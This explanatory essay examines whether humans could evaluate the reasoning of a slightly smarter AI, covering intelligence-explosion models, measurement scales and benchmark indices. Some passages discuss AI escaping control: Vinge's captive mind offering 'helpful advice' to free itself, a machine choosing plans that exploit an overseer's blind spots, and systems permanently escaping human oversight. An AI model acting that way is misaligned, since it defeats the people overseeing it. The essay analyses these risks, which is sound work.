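# Could a slightly smarter machine think in ways humans cannot follow?

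## The claim and what it means to follow a machine's reasoning

Superintelligence is the usual name for artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on such systems, defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Nobody has built one. Writers have speculated about such machines since at least the mid-twentieth century, mostly about whether they are possible, when they might arrive and whether people could survive them. A narrower question is whether people could follow such a machine's reasoning well enough to judge it, and how much smarter than people it would have to be before they could not.

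Some writers think that a machine only modestly more intelligent than people could have thoughts that no person could have, or grasp even with help. The machine would be to us roughly what the builders of a skyscraper are to a chimpanzee. Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, put this view bluntly in *The AI Revolution* (2015). He pictured animal minds on a staircase and imagined a machine two steps above us. He called it only "slightly" superintelligent, and held that we could never comprehend what it can do "even if the machine tried to explain it to us".

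Laid out as an argument, the view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines will come to exceed people in intelligence.
2. Minds stand on a single scale, so that one number could order them from less to more intelligent.
3. A small step up that scale can make a large difference to what a mind can think.
4. A mind cannot assess reasoning that it could not have produced.

Therefore people could not evaluate the reasoning of a machine modestly smarter than they are.

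Those who defend the first premise often rely on an intelligence explosion, a process in which machines improve machine intelligence and each improvement speeds or enlarges the next. But the conclusion requires only a machine somewhat smarter than us, however it became so.

The second premise, which the word "smarter" takes for granted, is that intelligence can be ordered on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially over time needs such a scale for its vertical axis. If there is no single scale, a machine might be far ahead of us at some tasks and behind at others, and people might still keep up in the abilities needed to judge its reasoning.

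Without the third premise, the conclusion would cover only machines enormously smarter than us, not modestly smarter ones. Defenders of this premise usually reason from apes, as Urban and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson have done, or from a picture of the scale of intelligence, like the one Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew to show how little of it human differences occupy. The fourth premise moves from a shortfall in ability to a failure of judgement. That is a bigger step than it looks, and the early writers on the subject did not quite take it.

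### Good, Vinge and the unpredictable machine

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician Irving John Good described runaway machine intelligence. He wrote that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, there would be an "explosion", and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the outcome could be Utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

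Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

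Under Good's condition, the machine itself supplies the instructions for controlling it. Those instructions would be useless unless people could understand them and had some reason to think they would work. Good seems to have expected at least that people would understand them, since he wanted the machine to be fluent in ordinary language partly so that it could later teach its own instructor quickly. He was less confident about the generations after the first, which ultraintelligent machines would design, writing "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

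In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity" and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge had already met the problem as a writer, because a character cleverer than the author has to do things that the author cannot think of. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, reprints a passage in which he recalls trying to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

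People now use Vinge's word more loosely. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that we are "in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) argues that we are not, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. It judges the claim by whether AI can improve itself, while Vinge's test was whether anyone can still see what comes next.

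Predicting a machine's choices, though, is different from evaluating them. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could reliably predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them, so weaker players cannot reliably predict them. But they can still have good reason to expect it to win. *Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer who has no idea what Deep Blue will do and gives each of twenty legal moves a 5 per cent chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same odds. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet he should bet on Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. He should also suspect that a bizarre move by Deep Blue is stronger than it looks, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

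An observer can be confident that Deep Blue will win without knowing which moves it will make, because the observer knows its programmers built it to win at chess. The example doesn't show whether the observer could understand the point of the bizarre move after seeing it and having time to study it. Vinge's thesis is about what people can know beforehand, while the fourth premise is about how well they can understand the reasoning when it is in front of them.

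### Checking the answer, checking the steps, understanding

"Evaluating" a machine's reasoning could mean at least three things, and the claim is much more believable for some of them than for others.

Checking an answer means establishing that a conclusion is right by any means, such as inspecting it or trying it out. For example, someone can check a solved sudoku by making sure that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are still in place. She can do this even if she is hopeless at solving sudoku, and she learns nothing about how the solver did it.

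A long tax calculation allows no such shortcut, because nothing about the final figure shows whether it is correct. An auditor has to check the steps, which means establishing that each step of an argument follows from those before it. She confirms, for example, that line 30 really is line 28 less line 29 and that the rate matches the table. She can do all this without knowing why the taxpayer owes so much, or whether a different arrangement would have halved the bill. She can also miss errors if the calculation is very long, since attention slips somewhere in a thousand lines even when each line is easy.

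A student can learn by rote Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof supposes that a finite list contains every prime, then multiplies the primes together and adds one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so its prime factors are missing from the list, which must therefore be incomplete. The student can recite this and confirm every line, yet be unable to explain why she adds one. A student who understands the proof can explain the purpose of that step and adapt the argument to show, for instance, that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of three when divided by four. Understanding, in this sense, means grasping why a conclusion holds well enough to explain it and use the idea elsewhere. Following a piece of reasoning means both checking its steps and understanding it.

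Any of these can be present without the others. A mathematician may see why a theorem ought to be true and still miss a mistake on page forty of the proof. People also want different things from a machine. A patient may be content with a drug that works. Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), argue that scientists should want more than working solutions, because science often aims at understanding, whereas technology is largely about doing a task well. On their account, a machine could produce every useful answer and still leave much of science undone.

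The fourth premise is false as it stands if "assess" means checking the answer, since plenty of people can verify a sudoku that they could not solve. If it means checking the steps, the auditor example counts against the premise. The premise looks strongest if "assess" means understanding, but it still needs revision, because nearly everyone who understands Euclid's proof learned it from somebody else and would never have come up with it. A defender has to mean reasoning that people could not have produced in a stronger sense, perhaps because it needs concepts that no amount of teaching would give them.

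### How strong a claim, and how large a gap

That repair separates two versions of the claim that writers often treat as one. The weak version is that evaluation gets harder and less reliable as the capability gap grows. The capability gap is the difference in ability, on the tasks in question, between a reasoner and the person or system judging it. The strong version is that evaluation becomes impossible, even with extra time, teaching or tools.

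Some people inside AI companies already assert something like the weak version. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it now takes AI to monitor the work of AI agents and that human ability alone has reached its limits. Her remark is some evidence that monitoring has become too big a job for unaided people. It is little evidence about whether the reasoning is beyond them, because a shortage of human attention may explain the problem as well as a shortage of human intelligence.

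An example in Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) comes nearer to the strong version but stops short of it. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would see the sense of running river water over its surfaces. They would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a good solution, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. Yudkowsky sets two conditions: nobody runs the machine for them, and nobody explains it. If someone ran it, they could check the answer by standing in the room, and some of them would presumably come to understand it if someone taught them the physics, which schools now teach. Urban's claim requires a deficit in the mind itself rather than a lack of knowledge, because his machine explains itself and we still do not understand.

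Kempes and Krakauer use a different comparison. They imagine that aliens land here already knowing everything that scientists hope to discover. Talking to them would be hard, and learning what they know might go in stages and take generations, but people would still make progress. The comparison assumes that the aliens are patient and that there is plenty of time.

The size of the gap matters as much as the strength of the claim. Good's machine "far" surpasses the cleverest person. The philosopher David Thorstad, who sets out the singularity hypothesis to examine it, describes artificial agents that quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. It is not very surprising that people might fail to follow a mind a thousand times more capable than theirs, if "a thousand times" means anything here. Urban's claim is distinctive because it applies the strong version to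 a modest gap.

But Urban's "slightly" superintelligent machine is, by his own account, as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. He can call that gap slight because he measures it against a staircase of intelligence that goes up a very long way, but it is immense compared with the gap between an average physicist and a brilliant one. Someone who accepts the claim for Urban's machine has not yet accepted it for one that is a bit better than the best human experts, which is presumably the kind people would meet first.

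Vinge distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than ours from one that is better in kind. He doubted that a thousand years of sped-up dog thought would produce a single human insight, and Urban says much the same of a chimpanzee. A sped-up human mind would produce more reasoning than people could keep up with, but it would still be human reasoning, and people could follow any particular piece given enough time. The strong version of the claim therefore needs a machine whose thinking differs from ours in quality.

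### Why people worried about catastrophe care

Someone who cannot evaluate a plan cannot tell whether it is good or harmful. Suppose a machine proposes a new way to run a national power grid and justifies it in a way no engineer can follow. The engineers can accept the plan and depend entirely on the machine's competence and aims. They can reject it and lose whatever good it would have done, while a less cautious rival may go ahead. Or they can look for a reason to trust the plan other than its justification, such as the machine's past record. This works well in chess, because everyone knows Deep Blue is built to win. When a machine's aims are in doubt, a plan that baffles people may be brilliant and still harm those it affects.

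Unlike a completed sudoku, a plan also can't be checked quickly and conclusively. Often the only conclusive check is to carry it out, which is too late for the plans that worry people most.

Vinge described an early dispute on this point. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, by rules or physical barriers, and use their results safely after examining them. This assumes that people can tell by examining a result whether it is safe to use. Vinge replied with a thought experiment. Imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do, so that one minute for them is nearly two years for you. Sooner or later, he thought, you would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. The captors might understand every word of the advice and still miss its purpose.

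So the danger exists even if the strong version of the claim is false. A judge who catches nine in ten harmful plans misses one in ten, and a machine that chose its proposals to exploit the judge's blind spots would get more through.

In September 2026 a group of researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a paper on what might happen if AI took over AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the fear as years of progress compressed into months or less. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), one of the paper's three classes of risk is that humans lose oversight of the automated research, possibly with very powerful systems escaping human control permanently. The plans people had to judge would then include designs for the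 next machine. If they could not evaluate those designs, they would have to rely on the current machine's assurances when approving its successor, which is roughly the reliance on the machine that Good's condition about docility already implied.

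## How an intelligence explosion would open a gap

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to out-design people would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Later writers have often questioned this. Their dispute bears on the argument's first premise, that machines will come to exceed people in intelligence, and on how large the capability gap would then become.

### The loop, step by step

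In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out Good's reasoning as a formal argument. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

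People could take the step from AI to AI+ themselves. If engineers reached a human-level machine through machine learning, they could probably improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and get something better. (Not every route allows this. A more faithful copy of a human brain would be no cleverer than the brain.)

The loop begins when engineers build a machine more intelligent than they are, say by 10 per cent. By Good's reasoning, that machine can design a machine that the engineers could not. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the twenty-fifth is more than ten times as intelligent as the engineers, and the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent.

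The generations might also get shorter, an idea Chalmers takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If the first generation takes two years and each machine works twice as fast as its designer, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process well before infinity.

He also considers what happens if the proportionality thesis fails. For example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 per cent above where it started, so there would be no explosion. But a machine a fifth more intelligent than the best human designers would still be AI+, and the claim about modest gaps concerns machines of just this sort.

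### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats an intelligence explosion as a question about investment. A machine can use its thinking to get itself faster hardware or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking and improve itself again. Yudkowsky calls the gain from each round the return on cognitive reinvestment.

His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A nuclear reaction keeps growing if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it produces fewer. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had been enough on their own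 to reach 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the size of the return.

Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. In a "fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more computing, so reinvestment soon adds almost nothing. In "combustion", machines gradually take over more of the world's research, and growth speeds up on a timescale that leaves people some chance to react. In an explosion, a machine gets large returns quickly by rewriting its own software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. He bases his case for an explosion partly on human evolution, where he argues that substantial gains in cognitive ability did not take exponentially more selection, although he calls his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified".

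### A simple model of the gap

An equation common in this literature makes the disagreement easier to see:

dI/dt = k·I^r

Here I is the machine's intelligence, with human level set at 1, and the left-hand side is the speed at which it grows. The constant k is that speed for a human-level machine. The exponent r determines how strongly the speed depends on current intelligence. If r is 1, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, doubling intelligence less than doubles the speed, so growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling intelligence more than doubles the speed, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

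The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how to get timings from such an equation. Each small gain takes an amount of time equal to its size divided by the current speed, and adding these up gives the time to any level. From human level to a level L that comes to:

- 2(√L − 1)/k for r = 0.5
- ln(L)/k for r = 1
- (1 − 1/L)/k for r = 2

Suppose k is 0.1 a year, so that a human-level machine improves at a rate of 10 per cent of human level a year.

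| Level reached | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times human | 0.98 years | 0.95 years | 0.91 years |
| 2 times human | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
| 10 times human | 43 years | 23 years | 9 years |
| 100 times human | 180 years | 46 years | 9.9 years |

The machine would take a little under a year to gain a 10 per cent lead, and the three values of the exponent r give answers that differ by less than four weeks. r hardly matters near human level, which is set at 1, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The wait depends on k instead, and halving k would double it to about two years. For a tenfold lead, the wait ranges from nine years to more than four decades, depending on r.

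A modestly smarter machine might come from ordinary engineering, without an intelligence explosion, so people who disagree bitterly about explosions may disagree little about small gaps. Something like this has already happened in single domains. Yudkowsky himself has remarked that Go programs improved impressively fast without anything he would count as a machine redesigning itself.

The model assumes that intelligence can be measured in units, since otherwise "ten times human level" means nothing. Ord notes that several recent models avoid this problem by measuring how efficiently a machine uses computing power. In those models, he says, the amount of labour explodes. A company would get the equivalent of vastly more researchers, but not a new kind of researcher. People could still follow any one piece of the work, as they could with Vinge's mind that merely runs faster.

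Ord's second worry is that the equation gives a smooth curve, while real improvements arrive in steps because a new system takes time to design and train. He proves that if each round of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, intelligence cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the improvements. The steps make almost no difference near human level, but they matter more later. In the r = 2 column, the equation gives infinity at year 10, but if the same improvements came once a year, the machine would be only about six times human level by then.

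### Environment, bottlenecks and diminishing returns

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In his view, human intelligence depends on a human body and culture, so a better brain would not by itself be much more intelligent. As evidence, he cited children who grow up in the wild and do not acquire language when they return to civilisation. He wrote that defenders of an intelligence explosion imagine intelligence as a "brain in jar" that could grow without limit whatever its situation.

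In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky denied that any major writer on the subject thinks intelligence works independently of its environment. But some minds work in a very wide range of environments, which is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. Engineers can also give a machine part of a culture as data. The Go program AlphaGo began with a large stock of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and played far better than any human after three days of playing against itself.

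That is a good answer to the jar, but Go is a favorable example because its rules determine the winner immediately and at no expense. A machine studying a disease has to wait for cells to grow. The September 2026 paper from GovAI, whose authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, draws a similar contrast. AI agents can quickly test whether a change improves an AI system, whereas progress in biology may depend on slower and costlier feedback from the world. On this view, Chollet's objection fits AI research less well than it fits most other fields.

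Chollet also objected that when one part of a system speeds up, the other parts hold it back. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how this could reduce an intelligence explosion to a short burst of progress. Suppose that building a model has two necessary stages of equal cost, and machines make one of them a thousand times cheaper. The whole job still costs about half what it did. Further progress on that stage is nearly worthless until people or machines improve the other.

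Computing power may be such a bottleneck, because researchers need it to test their ideas. According to GovAI's paper, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing as models grow. Nobody knows whether they do. Training runs, which can take three months or more, also limit how quickly one generation of models can follow another. Developers might get round this by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, though it is unclear how much this would help. Yudkowsky's more general reply is that an intelligent system, unlike uranium, looks for ways past an obstacle. This is a reason to expect such a system to overcome some bottlenecks, but hardly all of them.

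Thorstad argues that research has diminishing returns because good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. The history of research supports this. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Chalmers answered the diminishing returns objection by arguing that small differences in ability can have large effects on design. He compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would design nothing of importance. But one example is weak evidence, and Turing came to computing when nearly everything in it was still undiscovered.

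A better reply is that machines could supply the extra researchers. Whether they could do so fast enough depends on what economists call the returns to research effort. This number is different from the model's r, although both have a threshold at 1. Above 1, fully automated research would speed up, because each improvement would add enough machine labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next. The GovAI paper cites central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the returns stayed that high after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Both assumptions are very uncertain, and Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1, at the threshold.

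### What companies and economists have measured

By late 2026 Anthropic had measured some of this in its own work, and GovAI's paper reports the figures. AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By August 2026 AI was doing 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1 per cent in March. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also compared how well its models and its researchers decided how to take AI research forward. Cunningham and colleagues report that a model from April 2026 beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time, while models from 2025 did so 50 per cent of the time.

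These accounts come from the company they describe, and the share of work done by machines doesn't measure the rate of progress. If machines do a quarter of the tasks but researchers still wait weeks for experiments, progress might be only slightly faster. Researchers also suspect that the machines are taking the easy tasks. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that AI agents contribute to frontier research, but only on the easiest problems.

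Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. On past trends, making training methods about 2.7 times more efficient adds roughly 6.5 points on the index. Assuming returns to research of 1, they calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

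They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The economists think the staff's answer is probably too high, so the true figure may be lower. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they think the return has been rising, so the newest models may be closer to 15 per cent.

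The GovAI paper likewise says that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. It cites Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Two of those economists discuss the work in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They call their calibration "very loose" and say they are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

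Some forecasters make bolder predictions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The measurements above do not establish this prediction.

If an acceleration comes, it may be uneven. Chalmers pointed out that a machine could get ever better at designing machines without getting better at much else. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in work that a machine can check for itself, such as programming and mathematics, and slower progress in messier fields. If so, the gap would open first in fields where people also have the best chance of checking the answers.

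### How much time people would have

An intelligence explosion would matter most after the first small gap opens. In the model, a 10 per cent lead takes about 42 years to grow into a tenfold lead if r is 0.5, 22 years if r is 1, and 8 years if r is 2. If human-level machines improved ten times as fast, those periods would shrink to about 4 years, 2 years, and 10 months, respectively.

People could use that time to build tools for checking machines' work, and to learn from the machines while the gap was still narrow. Ord fears that a fast explosion would take away much of this chance, because larger jumps between releases would leave society little opportunity to learn from the mistakes of intermediate systems. He also expects capabilities to speed up more than safety research. GovAI's paper says that AI could accelerate safety research too, but warns that people who take less part in AI research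 may lose the expertise to spot problems in it.

Engineers who have two years with each machine can study how the fifth works before the sixth arrives, and perhaps ask the fifth to help them with the sixth. If a new machine arrives every month, they may have to judge the twenty-fifth when they have only just understood the third.

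## Whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale

Models of an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a quantity, with human level at 1 and a better machine at 1.1 or 10. Most people who argue about smarter machines never write down an equation, but many seem to picture the same quantity. Yudkowsky's version, in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), is a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein bunched near the left end. He puts imaginary minds, such as a computer the size of a planet, far to the right.

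Yudkowsky places Einstein and the village idiot close together because he is comparing brain designs. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he supposes that at most minor genetic differences separate them. A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either man's. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell which man was Einstein, and that our descendants may not see much difference either.

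Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006. He told Yudkowsky that it looked wrong and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized minds and Hofstadter apparently had not. Yudkowsky does not report Hofstadter's reasons, but an obvious one is that if the line measures what a mind can do rather than how it is built, Einstein belongs far from the village idiot, whose abilities, at least in theoretical physics, are much closer to a chimpanzee's.

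The two men agreed about the order but disagreed about the spacing. Yudkowsky's list of brain parts doesn't settle the spacing, because a chimpanzee has all three parts too. He would need a way to measure how different two designs are, and even a good one would not measure ability, since changing one character in a computer program can stop it working altogether.

A defender of the claim about slightly smarter machines might welcome both views. If Einstein's brain is nearly the same as the village idiot's but can do vastly more, then a small change can make a large difference to what a mind can think, as the argument's third premise requires. But the small change is then in design, while the large difference is in ability. Nothing follows about a machine that is slightly better in ability, which is what "slightly smarter" ordinarily means.

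### What "1 per cent smarter" would mean

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by what we can infer from their numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Survey answers are a common example. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) points out that we do not know whether "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from "neutral". An interval scale also has equal steps. In degrees Celsius, the rise from 10 to 20 is as large as the rise from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero.

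Percentages make sense only on a ratio scale. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, which would make the warmer one 36 per cent hotter. The real difference is about 3.5 per cent, measured on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero.

IQ is a weaker scale than Celsius. Test makers rank people by their raw scores, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) at 15. Someone with an IQ of 101 did better than roughly 53 per cent of people, while someone with an IQ of 100 did better than 50 per cent. The first person is not 1 per cent smarter than the second. If the makers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would have scored about 507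 and 500.

Equal differences in IQ may not reflect equal differences in intelligence. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a table in which Stevens listed raw scores under ordinal scales and standard scores, which include IQ, under interval scales with a question mark. The 2026 forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more bluntly that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test makers stipulated it.

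This problem affects the third premise as well as the phrase "1 per cent smarter". The premise calls a step small, which compares it with other steps, and that requires at least an interval scale. A ranking alone can show that a machine is above us, but not that it is only slightly above us. Chess ratings do support claims about the size of a difference, because they predict the odds of winning, but they measure only the ability to win at chess.

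### The g factor

The best evidence for a single scale comes from tests on people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that one general ability, which he called g, explains this pattern. Later researchers have found it in many populations and with many kinds of test.

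To extract such a factor, a researcher might give ten tests to a thousand people and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. She then finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. If the tests were uncorrelated, the best sum would capture only a tenth of the variation. If every pair had a correlation of 0.4, it would capture 46 per cent, which is (1 + 9 × 0.4) ÷ 10. With real tests, the figure is usually between 40 and 60 per cent.

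A single score from intelligence tests predicts outcomes beyond the tests, such as school results and performance at work, fairly well. This suggests that "smarter" means something when applied to people.

The general factor of intelligence, g, summarises differences between people, and an ability that hardly varies between people contributes almost nothing to it. Nearly every child learns to speak, so learning to speak barely affects anyone's score, although it is one of the most impressive things a human mind does. Likewise, a tailor could use one number for body size to sum up most of the variation in his customers' height, arm length and shoe size. The number works because all his customers have the same kind of body, and it would be no use for comparing a customer with an octopus.

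The choice of tests limits g as well. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes Chollet's observation that intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do, since there would be no point in setting the others. Human competence can also be narrow. In one of Chollet's examples, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than someone who simply goes to the farthest remaining point each time. Yampolskiy concludes that humans and other animals are competent in overlapping sets of tasks, and that no species' set contains all the others.

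The existence of g in humans gives little reason to expect that one number could rank a person and a machine. Machines might have their own common factor, but researchers would have to test machines to find it, and it might be made up differently from g.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

A definition that applied to any mind from the outset would avoid this difficulty. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

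Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π. An agent is anything that chooses actions in the light of what has happened so far, such as a person or a program.
- μ is an environment, meaning any task that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
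- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to be written for some particular computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justified halving the weight with each extra bit by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Deep Blue has very little intelligence on their measure. It plays chess superbly, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other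 environment. A simple program that records which actions brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher.

If the formula worked, it would give "1 per cent more intelligent" a meaning, which IQ cannot do. Its scale has a true zero, which means no reward in any environment, so a machine 1 per cent more intelligent would have a weighted total of rewards 1 per cent higher. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment, but that is perhaps an acceptable fault in a definition.

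The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Replacing one machine with another changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, and mathematicians can ignore this change for many purposes. But in the formula, each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, so a difference of 20 bits can make an environment count about a million times more.

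*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the machine chosen to set the weights. Hutter also helped to write the definition of intelligence that the paper criticises. In one example environment, the agent's first action brings either full reward for ever or none. If this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the total weight, an agent that happens to make the right first choice scores above 0.999 and one that makes the wrong choice scores below 0.001, whatever else either of them can do. More generally, for any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score as close as you like to the maximum. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, can score close to the minimum.

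These machines are contrived, and no one would choose them in practice. But Leike and Hutter found no principled way to tell which machines are sensible, which weakens the defense that any sensible machine would give sensible rankings. Requiring the machine to be easy to translate into a standard one still leaves someone to choose the standard. People who disagree about which tasks matter could have the same disagreement about which machine to use.

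There are other objections to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that nearly all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The formula shows that someone can define a single scale for every possible mind, but not that there is a scale everyone has reason to accept.

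### One number for AI systems

Benchmarks, the standard tests of what an AI model can do, give results surprisingly similar to Spearman's. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on two benchmarks. The median is still 0.68 when the benchmarks belong to different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which economists have used to estimate whether AI progress sustains itself, relies on this pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it:

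score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73 per cent, and one two units above scores 88 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.
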